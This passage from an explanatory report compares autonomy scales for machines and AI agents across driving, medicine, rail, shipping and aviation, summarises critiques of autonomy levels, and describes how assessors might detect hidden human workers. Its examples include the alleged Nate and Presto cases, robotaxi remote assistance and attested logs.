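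Huang and colleagues use a washing machine to explain why three axes are needed. It needs nobody during a wash cycle, so it would score high if human independence were the only axis, yet few people would call it highly autonomous. The other two axes account for how little it does and how simple its surroundings are.

Their reference table describes scores of 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, and leaves users to fill in the scores between them.

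| Score | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simplest yes-or-no tasks | Static and simple | Remote control |
| 1 | Single skills | Static and simple; most moves work | Person decides and sets waypoints; interacts for 66–95% of the time |
| 4 | Tasks for one vehicle; limited replanning | Changing but simple | Person approves decisions; 36–65% |
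| 7 | Team tasks; a lot of replanning | Highly changeable, complex or hostile | Person sets strategic goals; 6–35% |
| 10 | Several teams together; all planning in real time | Fewest workable moves, greatest risk | Interaction close to zero |

A single scale lets a buyer compare machines as different as a driverless airport shuttle on a closed track and a robot that searches collapsed buildings. The shuttle runs all day without an operator, so an assessor might give it 9 for human independence. It follows a fixed route through simple surroundings, which suggests 1 for its mission and 1 for its surroundings. The search robot's operator sets waypoints and spends 80% of the mission at the controls, so it gets 1 for human independence. It might get 4 for its mission, since it is a single vehicle that replans a little, and 7 for its surroundings, since it works in rubble. From these scores, a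 buyer can see that the shuttle needs far less help and that the robot has a far harder job.

Adding the scores would hide this, because the shuttle totals 11 and the robot 12. For the same reason, most of the working group considered a single number too simple.

The scores are less comparable than they look in the table. Assessors score each measure for each subtask, then combine the scores using weights that reflect how much each measure matters. In the group's worked example, a subtask scores 6 and 8 on two measures with weights of 1 and 1.2. The group divides the weighted total, 15.6, by the number of measures to get 7.8. Dividing by the total weight, 2.2, would give 7.1. With the same weights, the group's method would give two perfect 10s a combined score of 11. The group hadn't settled whether the weights should add up to a fixed number, so two programmes could get different scores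 from identical measurements. Users could also define their own final levels from the reference descriptions.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged that comparisons between programmes "might or might not be feasible". In one of their examples, a large ground vehicle can cross a wide ditch but not a narrow bridge, while a small one can cross the bridge but not the ditch, so different parts of the same landscape are difficult for each. They also expected each programme to adapt a generic core to its own needs. NIST had already done this in 2004, when Huang's *Terminology for Specifying the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems* defined terms for vehicles in the air, on the ground and in the water, and added extensions for one Army programme.

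### Scales for AI of any kind

ALFUS applies to machines that act on the physical world, so it doesn't cover the refund agent. Other researchers want a common scale for AI systems in general, partly because people in the field use the same words for different things. Lassiter and Bent point out that OpenAI defines agents by their ability to accomplish tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic defines them by a language model's control over its own process and tools. They warn that researchers without shared criteria may test very different systems under one name. They therefore sort existing tests by five dimensions, one of which is autonomy.

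Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a general scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. They rate a system's capability separately from the role it plays. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but people may still choose a lower level for a particular task. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) compare the proposal to the driving levels and describe autonomy as central to its account of both capability and risk.

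ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard that defines AI terms, describes degrees of automation for all kinds of systems. These degrees resemble those in the driving scale but are not specific to driving.

| Level | *Levels of AGI*: the AI's role | ISO/IEC 22989: degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI | None: the operator is in full control |
| 1 | Tool: does routine subtasks under a person's control | Assistance: the system helps an operator |
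| 2 | Consultant: does substantial work when a person calls on it | Partial: some functions run automatically under outside control |
| 3 | Collaborator: works with a person as an equal | Conditional: the system works while someone stands ready to take over |
| 4 | Expert: leads, with guidance from a person | High: the system does parts of its mission without outside intervention |
| 5 | Agent: works fully autonomously | Full: the system does its entire mission without outside intervention |
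| 6 | (none) | Autonomy: the system can change its own goals or domain of use without outside control |

ISO's top level matches the strict definitions of "autonomous" that almost no commercial system meets, and the standard has graded levels below it for all other systems. An assessor can apply this scale to the refund agent as written. The agent is at Level 4 if its mission is to settle every refund request, because clerks handle some of them, and at Level 5 if its mission is to settle only the requests it doesn't pass to clerks. The common vocabulary therefore works only if a claim about a system's autonomy defines its mission.

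Feng and colleagues propose a scale based on what the user must do, a question that applies equally to a nurse, a pilot and a clerk. Its terms don't match those in *Levels of AGI*, which uses "consultant" for the AI rather than the user.

Liu and colleagues apply the five user roles to seven types of agent, including coding assistants, trading agents, tools that advise doctors and driverless cars. They combine the role with twelve risk scores, such as how easily people can undo the agent's actions, to place each agent in one of three risk tiers. A refund agent reaches the highest tier because it can complete payments on its own authority, and a driverless car reaches it because nobody supervises the car. The tier can't show which is more autonomous, but the user's role can. Their example shows how to use the method but not whether assessors in different sectors would choose the same role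 for similar systems.

### Human time as a common unit

Supporters of a single scale who distrust named levels can measure autonomy in time instead. METR's time horizon is stated in hours of skilled human work, a unit that exists in every sector. Time can also measure human involvement, as it does in ALFUS's human independence axis.

The ALFUS measure divides the operators' time by the length of the mission, which suits vehicles but gives odd results for software. Suppose the refund agent takes 20 seconds for each of 100 requests, and clerks then spend ten minutes on each of the five it passes on. The job takes about 83 minutes and clerks work for 50 of them, or 60%, so the agent scores 4 for human independence. If the agent were 20 times slower, the job would take about 717 minutes, the clerks' share would fall to 7%, and the agent would score 7, although it needed the same help.

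Dividing by the time people would need without the system avoids the problem. If a clerk working alone takes four minutes per refund, 100 refunds take 400 minutes, and the 50 minutes people still spend are 12.5% of the original work, however fast the agent is. An assessor could do the same calculation for a hospital system that reads scans. If a radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan and two minutes to check the system's reading, 20% of the work remains. The two percentages can be compared as shares of labour, provided the quality of the work hasn't changed. They don't show whether the remaining minutes contain the hardest decisions.

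### One model in many sectors

General-purpose models have strengthened the practical argument for a common scale. A driving system works only in vehicles, but one language model can power a refund agent, a legal assistant and a hospital's appointment desk. When the developer updates that model, the certificates of all these products may lapse together.

Suppose six sectors each require an assessment of 20 working days. With separate scales, each new version of the model needs 120 days of work. If 15 of the 20 days go on questions that are the same in every sector, such as how often the model asks for help it doesn't need, doing that part once instead of six times would save 75 days. In general, sharing c days of work across k sectors saves (k − 1) × c days per version. If only two days can be shared, the saving is ten days, so this argument for one scale depends on how much of the assessment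 is the same in every sector.

Separate rules can also leave gaps. Liu and colleagues report that US guidance for banks on model risk, including SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI. A bank's refund agent would then fall outside the rules for the bank's other models. Products that cross sectors create a different problem. A pharmacy's agent might refund purchases, answer questions about medicines and book vaccinations. A payments regulator could grade the refunds and a health regulator the advice, with neither able to convert its grades to the other's scale, and there might be no grade for the agent's decision about when to bring in a pharmacist.

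Sectors could share one scale but set different limits. A health regulator could allow only Level 2 systems to advise on prescriptions while a shop used a Level 5 system for $5 vouchers, and each could still understand the other's certificates.

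## The case for separate scales, or none

A shared scale helps only if each grade describes the same arrangement of people and machines in every sector. Regulators and engineers in several sectors have instead built scales around their own work. Some researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, advise against using autonomy levels in any sector, including driving.

### What each sector grades

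Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots in 2017. Rail operators use five grades of automation, which describe who does each job on a train. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, drew up four degrees of autonomy for a review of how its rules apply to automated ships. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI in aviation into three levels, each with two parts. The table compares these scales with the driving levels.

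| Scale | What moves a system up | Who the fallback is | How long that person has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (SAE, 0 to 5) | The system takes over steering and speed, then watching the road, then its own fallback, then every road a driver could use | Driver up to Level 2; a person ready to take over at Level 3; the system from Level 4 | No warning time up to Level 2; at least several seconds at Level 3 |
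| Surgical robots (Yang, 0 to 5) | The robot goes from following the surgeon's movements to doing set tasks, proposing plans and making medical decisions | Surgeon up to Level 4; nobody at Level 5 | Not stated |
| Rail (0 to 4) | The system takes over driving between stations, then watching the track, then doors and emergencies | Driver up to Grade 2; an attendant on board at Grade 3; the system and remote staff at Grade 4 | Not stated |
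| Ships (IMO, 1 to 4) | Control moves from the crew to people elsewhere, then to the ship's software | Crew at Degrees 1 and 2; remote operators at Degree 3; not stated at Degree 4 | Not stated |
| Aviation AI (EASA, 1A to 3B) | Authority over decisions and actions passes from the user to the system | User at Levels 1 and 2; a person whom the system alerts at 3A; nobody at 3B | Not stated |

An assessor can't convert grades from one scale to another. For example, a ship at Degree 3 has no crew on board, but a person elsewhere steers it. A car that a person steers remotely can be at Level 0 on the driving scale, because that person still does all the driving. An assessor who treated the third of four ship degrees as a fairly high driving level would credit the ship with work that a human does.

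Level 3 also means different things for surgeons and drivers, who are needed most at different times. A surgeon chooses or approves a plan, and the robot then carries it out. A driver may have no part in the plan but must take over if the car can't cope.

Only the driving scale covers how long the person has to respond. It can be vague about this because a car that gets no answer can usually stop. A surgical robot that stops halfway through a stitch leaves the patient with an open wound, and an aircraft can't stop in the air. A surgeon two floors away might be an adequate fallback for a robot holding a camera but useless for one cutting near an artery. Supporters of separate scales can argue that each sector has to define fallback for itself, because only people who know the work can say what counts as a safe interruption.

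Spaceflight also has its own scale. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues list six levels that LaVallee and colleagues designed for spacecraft, which distinguish between reasoning on the ground and on board. This distinction matters for a distant spacecraft because commands from Earth may arrive too late to deal with an urgent problem. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds has no use for it, since the location of the agent's computer makes little difference to customers.

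Separate scales also let regulators move at their own speed, because they don't have to wait for each other to agree on what a level means. In June 2025 the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee planned to adopt a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only its Levels 1 and 2, and in November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI.

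However, the boundaries between sectors are hard to draw. Medicine already has more than one scale. In *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) drew on the driving and surgical levels to make a three-level scale for AI agents that work with medical images and records. At Level 1, the agent answers requests and a clinician confirms every decision. At Level 2, it plans the work and uses tools by itself, but a clinician reviews the results before anyone acts on them. At Level 3, it runs the whole process and calls a person only for exceptions, which Zhu and colleagues say no current system fully does.

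Under separate scales, a hospital could use a surgical robot rated Level 3, whose surgeon approves each plan, alongside a reporting agent also rated Level 3, which nobody routinely checks. Staff who moved between the two would have to remember which scale applied. A common scale would remove this confusion.

### The Defense Science Board's advice

The US armed forces had wanted a common scale, and ALFUS was one attempt to provide it. A task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, later reviewed many of the studies of autonomy levels that the Department of Defense had paid for. Its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), recommended that the department abandon levels.

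The task force objected that a single level can't describe a whole mission, because a system can be at several levels at once. People may control one function while the computer handles another. For example, a drone might fly between waypoints by itself while a person decides where to point its camera. The division of control also changes between take-off, the main part of the flight and landing.

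Levels also led planners to concentrate on the machine and neglect the people working with it. Planners had expected to keep 20 drone patrols in the air, but demand grew to 85 around the clock, and 170 people commonly supported each one. The extra data from Predator drones required 30% more analysts, yet only 5% of it reached soldiers on foot. A level assigned to the aircraft would not have reflected this work.

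The task force also found that developers used the levels as a roadmap, aiming for the computer functions the next level required when they should have sought the best combination of human and machine abilities. In the task force's view, this produced brittle designs that needed extra staff whenever conditions changed.

The Defense Science Board proposed that designers look at each system in three ways:

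- **By user.** A vehicle operator, a team leader and a mission commander make different decisions, and the computer might help with any of them.
- **By phase.** Designers should decide how to divide the work separately for the start, middle and end of a mission.
- **By trade-off.** More automation can improve one kind of performance and harm another, for example by making a system precise in familiar situations but poor at handling surprises.

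The refund shop could use the same three views. The agent might help clerks decide cases but not help their manager spot fraud across many customers. It might handle requests alone but need a clerk when a customer disputes the result. It might apply the refund policy precisely on ordinary days but fail when a supplier recalls a product and 3,000 customers write in one morning.

The framework had some influence. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) still presented it as the background to the department's plans in March 2015, although a briefing can't show whether programme managers used it.

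The task force based its advice on a review of programmes and studies, not on a comparison of projects with and without levels. It also asked whether levels help people design systems, while a buyer wants to know whether a seller's claim is true. Its objection that a system can be at several levels at once applies less to the driving scale, since SAE International grades each feature separately. But even one driving feature combines functions such as watching, planning and steering.

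### Able, free and understood

In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) took up the Board's advice and gave further reasons for it. They argue that "autonomy" mixes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, with self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. These correspond roughly to capability and authority.

A single scale can't represent both a machine's abilities and the freedom people give it, because a machine can be high on one and low on the other. NASA engineers didn't trust the early Mars rovers to use all their abilities, so a large team directed them closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite mistake over-trust, where people give a machine more freedom than its abilities justify.

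A machine that is able and free to act alone can still be difficult to work with. Suppose the refund agent correctly settles 900 requests a day without help. A customer calls to ask why she received $40 and not $60. The clerk can't find out how the agent chose the amount, and so can't explain the decision or tell whether it was a mistake. Bradshaw and colleagues regard a machine's ability to make itself understood as part of good teamwork, but levels of autonomy leave it out.

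They also dispute that levels form a proper order, since it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. An agent that pays without asking but reports every payment may be more or less autonomous than one that asks before paying but hides how it chose the sum. An assessor would have to decide how much weight to give asking and reporting before ranking the two.

Another of their objections concerns what happens after a company automates a job. They cite the "law of stretched systems", which David Woods, a co-author of the article, formulated with Erik Hollnagel. According to this law, people use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If the refund agent halves the time clerks spend on each request, the shop may promise same-day refunds and accept claims it used to refuse. The clerks could then be as busy as before, although the agent does exactly what its level specifies.

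The article is an essay that supports these points with examples and earlier research. It shows that a level leaves out things that matter to the people working with a machine. It doesn't show that people make worse decisions when they read a level instead of a longer description, which would be a stronger reason to drop levels.

### One level for each function

Parasuraman and colleagues offered a less drastic remedy in 2000 by giving each of their four functions its own level of automation. They wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far, and they started from the premise that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them.

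NASA researchers used the same principle in a planning tool for spacecraft. According to Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, Proud and colleagues broke a flight management system into functions and looked for the safest, most efficient and least costly level of autonomy for each.

The next table shows why separate levels matter by grading two invented refund agents on Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts without involving anyone.

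| Function | Agent A | Level | Agent B | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finds the order and the customer's photos | 10 | A clerk types in the details | 1 |
| Analysing it | Settles whether the goods are damaged | 10 | Suggests an assessment, and a clerk settles it | 4 |
| Choosing an action | Suggests a sum, and a clerk decides | 4 | Decides the sum | 10 |
| Carrying it out | A clerk sends the money | 1 | Sends the money | 10 |
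| Average | | 6.25 | | 6.25 |

Both agents average 6.25, so an assessor who rounded to one overall grade would put both at Level 6. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, a Level 6 agent would pay after a limited time unless a clerk objected, which neither agent does.

The two agents also need different safeguards. Agent A might misread a photo and lead the clerk to pay by mistake, so the shop should show clerks the photo. Agent B might send the wrong sum without anyone noticing, so the shop should set a limit in the payment tool.

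A defender of single grades could propose grading agents only on choosing the action, instead of averaging the levels, but the agent with the higher grade could still leave more work to people. Agent A would be at Level 4 and Agent B at Level 10. Suppose a refund takes a clerk four minutes without an agent, one minute with Agent A and three minutes with Agent B. Agent B would then leave 75% of the work to people, compared with 25% for Agent A.

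Rating each function separately makes systems harder to rank. Four functions with ten levels each allow 10,000 profiles, and many pairs of systems have no clear order because each is higher on some function. Separate ratings also don't address Bradshaw and colleagues' complaint that levels ignore teamwork.

### Whether levels predict what people do

An autonomy level often includes an assumption about how people will perform. A Level 3 driving feature is safe only if the person in the driver's seat notices the request to take over and responds well. If the level reliably predicted that performance, a certificate could replace testing the drivers or clerks.

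David Kaber, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, opened a debate on levels of automation in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists criticisms he discussed, including that levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber wanted to improve levels rather than discard them. His 2019 paper, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, explains that designers need a description of people's performance, workload and awareness of the situation at each level, both in normal conditions and when something goes wrong. He used the driving levels as his example and, according to EE World, assigned people more monitoring and intervention at Level 3 than SAE International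 does.

Mica Endsley, who devised a set of automation levels with Kaber in 1999, agreed in her reply that levels are useful but saw them as one factor among several. Her model of how people oversee automated systems also includes the design of the display and the way people and the system interact. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum" in which people become less aware of what is happening, and less able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable. In her account, the level of automation therefore affects human performance but can't predict it without the other factors.

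Kaber and Endsley disagree mainly about where to add detail. Kaber would add it to the levels, so that each one also described how people behave. Endsley would add it to a larger model in which the level is one entry. Under either approach, an assessor checking the refund agent would look at the clerks as well as the grade.

Other replies ranged from support to rejection. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defended levels and argued that changes to his own model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. By Kaber's account, Naikar objected that levels describe who does what and not who could do it, and Cummings saw no use for them in design beyond classifying systems. Sheridan, who helped invent levels, doubted that dividing work between people and machines could ever become a science. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he also said he never meant levels to prescribe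 design, and that he gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that don't suit their context.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study complex control rooms such as those in nuclear plants, gave the harshest reply. Their *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* examined the evidence behind a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments on how the degree of automation affects people. Only four of the experiments used anyone other than students, and in one of those four, military staff did tasks outside their expertise.

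They looked at those four experiments and added one of their own, with licensed nuclear operators in a full simulator. They used Kendall's tau, a measure of whether two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means performance rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means no consistent relation. For routine performance on the main task, tau was 1 for airline pilots, about −0.8 for the military staff working outside their expertise, and 0 for air traffic controllers, active-duty military personnel and the nuclear operators.

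Five experiments with such different results give an assessor no basis for predicting how trained people will perform at a given level of automation. The nuclear experiment runs against Endsley's conundrum, since operators' awareness rose over four levels. But the zeros don't prove that automation had no effect, because the ranking method counts two results as different only if the difference is statistically significant, so a small experiment can easily score 0. Jamieson and Skraaning also have doubts about the method, and had not yet published their own experiment when they wrote.

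Their evidence from industry also counts against levels. A 2013 report on flight automation found that several airlines had begun with strict levels and then dropped them. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off in combinations that can't be ranked from least to most automated. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that the driving scale leaves out systems such as automatic emergency braking, so two cars could have the same level even if only one brakes automatically for a pedestrian.

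### What the critics would check

The critics would have assessors verify different things. The Defense Science Board wanted designers to state how functions are divided between people and computers, and how that division changes during a mission. Naikar distinguishes what someone does from what they could do, so assessors would need to check permissions as well as behaviour. Bradshaw and colleagues stress how people and machines coordinate, including when they hand work to each other.

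Hazards matter because automation may leave people with the most difficult ones. Kaber points out that driving systems currently handle frequent, minor hazards and leave rare, severe ones to the driver. Drivers meanwhile get less practice, and their skills may fade faster than engineers can automate the harder cases. Clerks at the refund shop could have the same problem. If the agent handles every ordinary request for a year, a clerk hired that year will have seen only the exceptions and may not recognise when the agent gets an ordinary request wrong.

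The table turns these concerns into checks on the refund agent.

| What to check | What the shop claims | How an assessor could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | The agent finds the order, applies the policy and pays; clerks judge photos of damage | Follow 50 requests from start to finish and record who did each step |
| Permissions | The agent can pay up to $100 without a clerk | Read the payment tool's settings and attempt a payment of $101 |
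| Handovers | A clerk replies within 30 minutes at any hour and sees the whole conversation | Send cases that need a clerk at noon and at 3 a.m., time the replies and check what the clerk can see |
| Hazards | The agent never refunds the same order twice | Request the same refund from two email addresses |

An overall grade could be correct even if any of these claims were false. For example, an agent might hand over a case exactly as its level required, but the customer would still wait until morning if the clerk took nine hours to answer at night. The shop can also use each check to see what to fix.

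Fifty on-time replies out of 50 would rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at 95% confidence. The critics wrote mainly for designers and don't say how many late replies should count as a failure.

The list is also harder to use than a level. A shop comparing ten agents would have ten lists to read, and each seller might divide the work into different functions. One might count "checking eligibility" as a single function, while another splits it into checking the date, the price and the condition of the goods. Sellers could solve this by agreeing on the functions, as SAE International did when it defined the driving task. But that agreement would be a standard for refund agents, with its own functions and hazards, and a hospital or a shipping company would need a different one.

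## Whether hidden people are doing the work

An assessor can trust an autonomy level, a test score or a list of functions only if she knows whether the system or hidden people did the work. Suppose the refund shop's agent can't judge photos of damaged goods, so forty contractors abroad review the photos and type in the decisions. The customer gets the same email and refund either way. A tester who sends 500 requests and sees only the replies will credit the agent with the contractors' work, and the agent will score higher if the contractors are careful.

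US authorities have brought two cases in which they say people secretly did work that a company credited to AI.

### Nate's shopping app

Albert Saniger founded Nate around 2018. Its app offered to buy an item from any online shop with a single tap, supposedly using AI to choose the size, enter the addresses and payment details, and confirm the order. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud.

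In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, alleges that Saniger, the CEO, told investors that the app was fully automated except for certain "edge cases", while its actual automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Prosecutors allege that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand. They also allege that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard that displayed it and described the data as a trade secret. He raised more than $40 million from investors.

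These are allegations, and other accounts of the same facts are less extreme. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, filed a parallel civil suit and alleges in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025) that Nate relied "in large part" on contract workers. According to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*, sources told a news outlet in 2022 that people had handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's purchases during 2021. Even 60% would contradict a claim that people handled only edge cases. Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025), and a $250,000 bond allows him to live in Spain. No court had ruled on the allegations by then.

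The "edge cases" exception also made the claim very hard to test. It set no limit on their number, so Saniger could have called any purchase that needed a person an edge case.

Prosecutors also allege that in late 2021 Saniger had engineers build simple bots to complete some purchases, although he had told investors that Nate didn't use bots. A bot that completes a purchase without human help is autonomous in the sense used here, but it isn't the AI that investors thought they were paying for. An assessor therefore has to ask separately whether a person did the work and whether the advertised program did it.

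### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, which takes orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found that the company had misled investors about how much of this work people did. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC ordered it to commit no further violations but imposed no fine, after considering the company's finances.

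Presto deployed three versions of the product, which relied on people to different degrees.

| Version | In use | What remote workers did |
|---|---|---|
| Technology from a supplier, Hi Auto | From at least November 2021, at Presto's largest customer | Supported the system to some extent; Presto didn't know how much |
| Presto's own original version | From September 2022 | Entered every order |
| Presto's own later version | In a pilot from June 2023 | Entered about 70% of orders, until at least December 2023 |

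In the original version of Presto's order-taking product, software turned the customer's speech into text. Workers in countries such as the Philippines and India read the text and entered the order, and software converted the confirmation into speech. The system couldn't process an order without these workers. Yet between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto stated in five filings that the product eliminated human order taking.

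Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted only interventions by restaurant staff, not those by remote workers. In December 2023 it disclosed that the average rate at restaurants using its own technology was 85%. At that rate, restaurant staff would not have stepped in on 850 of 1,000 orders, but with the original version remote workers would still have entered all 1,000.

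The later version did some of the work itself. If the 85% figure also applied to it, restaurant staff would have stepped in on 150 of 1,000 orders and remote workers would have entered 700. Some orders might have involved both, so the true share of orders without human help would have been between 15% and 30%.

A stock analyst who followed Presto had assumed the reported rates covered any human intervention. Some of Presto's executives saw the problem, and one warned colleagues in January 2023 that the company was telling investors about accuracy above 95% while people processed all the orders. Presto began to correct the record only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November 2023 it disclosed that over 70% of orders needed a remote worker. A month later it explained that this figure applied to the few pilot sites and that at most other sites it was 100%.

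Presto's internal messages also show why a high score can mislead a tester. In January 2022 an executive wrote that accuracy wasn't a major concern with people involved, because they could raise it to 95% or more. A tester who ordered 200 meals and checked the receipts would have been measuring the workers' performance as well as the speech recognition.

A seller may not know how much of the work people are doing. The SEC found that Presto lacked a detailed understanding of how much human help its supplier's technology needed. The refund shop would be in the same position if it rented its agent from another company, so even an honest statement that nobody is involved would be weak evidence.

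### Advising a machine and driving it

Robotaxi companies openly employ people who help their cars remotely, whereas prosecutors allege that Nate hid its use of human workers. But the robotaxi companies don't disclose how often their remote workers help.

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified that the company's remote staff "provide guidance" and do not drive the cars, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino 'response agents' for help* (2026). When a Waymo car encounters something confusing, such as an unusual obstacle, it can request information about the scene from a worker. NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* quotes a 2024 Waymo post saying that the car keeps using its other information while it waits for an answer and after it gets one. The same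 article calls the workers "remote drivers", which confuses guiding a car with driving it.

A delay in the connection is much more dangerous when a person drives the car remotely than when they advise it. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates, so the car depends on the connection from moment to moment, whereas an adviser answers a question and the car decides what to do with the answer. Some research suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car travelling at 30 miles per hour moves about 4 metres in that time.

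Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff, and all seven refused to disclose how often those staff step in (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, 2026). Tesla told him that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's averaged 150 milliseconds for domestic staff and 250 for overseas staff.

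Markey argues that frequent human help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. Their refusal to disclose how often people help doesn't show that the help is frequent, but it prevents outsiders from checking.

Crash reports show some cases of remote driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*, citing an analysis by the news site Electrek, describes five collisions after a remote operator took over a Tesla robotaxi. One car hit a parked vehicle at about 0.4 miles per hour, and another hit a construction barrier at 9 miles per hour. Without the total number of takeovers, these crashes don't show how often Tesla's cars need a remote driver. Waymo told Markey that a trained worker can move a blocked car forward at up to 2 miles per hour, but that nobody had used this tool outside training.

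Remote advice can also change what a car does. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The worker never touched the controls, but the information changed the car's behaviour, so it counts as an intervention.

The distinction between advising and driving also applies to home robots. If a remote employee wears a headset and moves a robot's arms to load a dishwasher, the employee is driving the robot. If the robot sends a picture and the employee taps the rack where a glass should go, the employee is advising it. The dishwasher gets loaded either way, and a promotional video would look much the same. A company that tells its customers about the employee isn't deceiving them, but if the employee moves the arms, the company still can't claim that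 the robot loads dishwashers autonomously.

### What an outsider can check

Response times can sometimes rule out a human typist. A person who types 40 words a minute needs three minutes to write a 120-word reply, so if the refund agent sends one in five seconds, nobody typed it. But a contractor could still have made the decision by clicking "pay" while software wrote the message, or a person could correct the payment an hour later. Slow replies are weak evidence of human involvement, because software also slows down under heavy load or when a model works through a hard case. Li's attempt to identify human-run accounts on Moltbook from their posting times had a similar weakness.

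An assessor can check for hidden workers by sending many requests at once. If each of N requests takes a person t minutes, finishing them all within T minutes takes about N × t / T people. Suppose the assessor sends 400 photo claims and a contractor needs three minutes for each. The shop's forty contractors would need half an hour, and finishing in one minute would take 1,200 people. If all the answers arrive within a minute, people almost certainly aren't deciding every case.

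A load test for hidden workers has to use hard cases, because the agent may handle easy ones alone and pass only the hard ones to people. The shop may also limit how many requests one customer can send. Load tests on Nate would have been expensive. If it had 300 contractors who each took five minutes per purchase, they could have completed 3,600 purchases an hour, and an assessor would have had to make more than that to overwhelm them.

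An agent that settles hard cases only during office hours probably relies on office workers. One that also settles them at 3 a.m. may rely on workers in another time zone, since 3 a.m. in New York in July is 3 p.m. in Manila. Testing at odd hours could easily have missed the contractors in the Philippines who worked for Nate and Presto.

*Staffing and payment records.* A company that secretly employs hundreds of people has to pay them. If the refund shop handled 30,000 requests in a month and its invoices show 6,400 hours of contract labour for that month, it paid for almost 13 minutes of work per request, about three times what a clerk working alone would need.

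Investors, auditors and regulators can ask for such records, but most customers can't. The records can also mislead. A supplier may employ the workers, as may have happened in Presto's first deployments, or the company may list them as customer support. Some contractors may only label examples for training, which isn't an intervention because it doesn't change or complete a customer's request.

Staffing figures can show the most human help a system could be getting, even when the company won't say how much it gets. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at a time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If every car were on the road, at most 2.3% could have a worker's full attention at once, so the remote staff can't be driving the fleet. They could still help often. If each request took 30 seconds,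 70 people could answer 8,400 an hour, or nearly three per car. Both limits rest on Waymo's own figures and would be higher if fewer cars were in use.

Site visits can miss remote workers. An assessor who visits the shop's office may see no clerks at work because the contractors are elsewhere. A visitor to a restaurant using Presto's original version would have seen the system take orders without help from restaurant staff, which matched Presto's reported rate, but would have learned nothing about the remote workers. A robotaxi passenger likewise can't count the car's requests for advice.

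A visitor can learn more by disconnecting the machine from the network. If a home robot keeps loading the dishwasher while offline, no remote employee is moving its arms. If it stops, that doesn't prove a person was controlling it, because its AI model may run in a data centre. Several robotaxi companies told Markey that their cars often pull over when they can't reach remote staff in time. Such a stop would show that the car relies on remote staff, but not how often they help it.

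### Attested logs

All these checks infer who did the work from indirect signs. Attestation instead ties an output to a particular program, using a processor with a sealed area that the computer's owner can't read or alter. It would work like this for the refund agent:

1. The shop loads the agent's software into the sealed area.
2. The processor calculates a hash of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the code.
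3. The software creates a signing key that never leaves the sealed area. The processor signs the hash and the matching public key with a key of its own, which the chipmaker vouches for.
4. The software signs each decision and log entry with its own key. An assessor checks the signatures and compares the hash with that of the version an inspector has read.

A contractor who typed a reply outside the sealed area couldn't produce a valid signature for it. If the shop showed an inspector one program and ran another, the hash would change. This would partly answer the objection in *VET Your Agent* about an agent's independence from its host.

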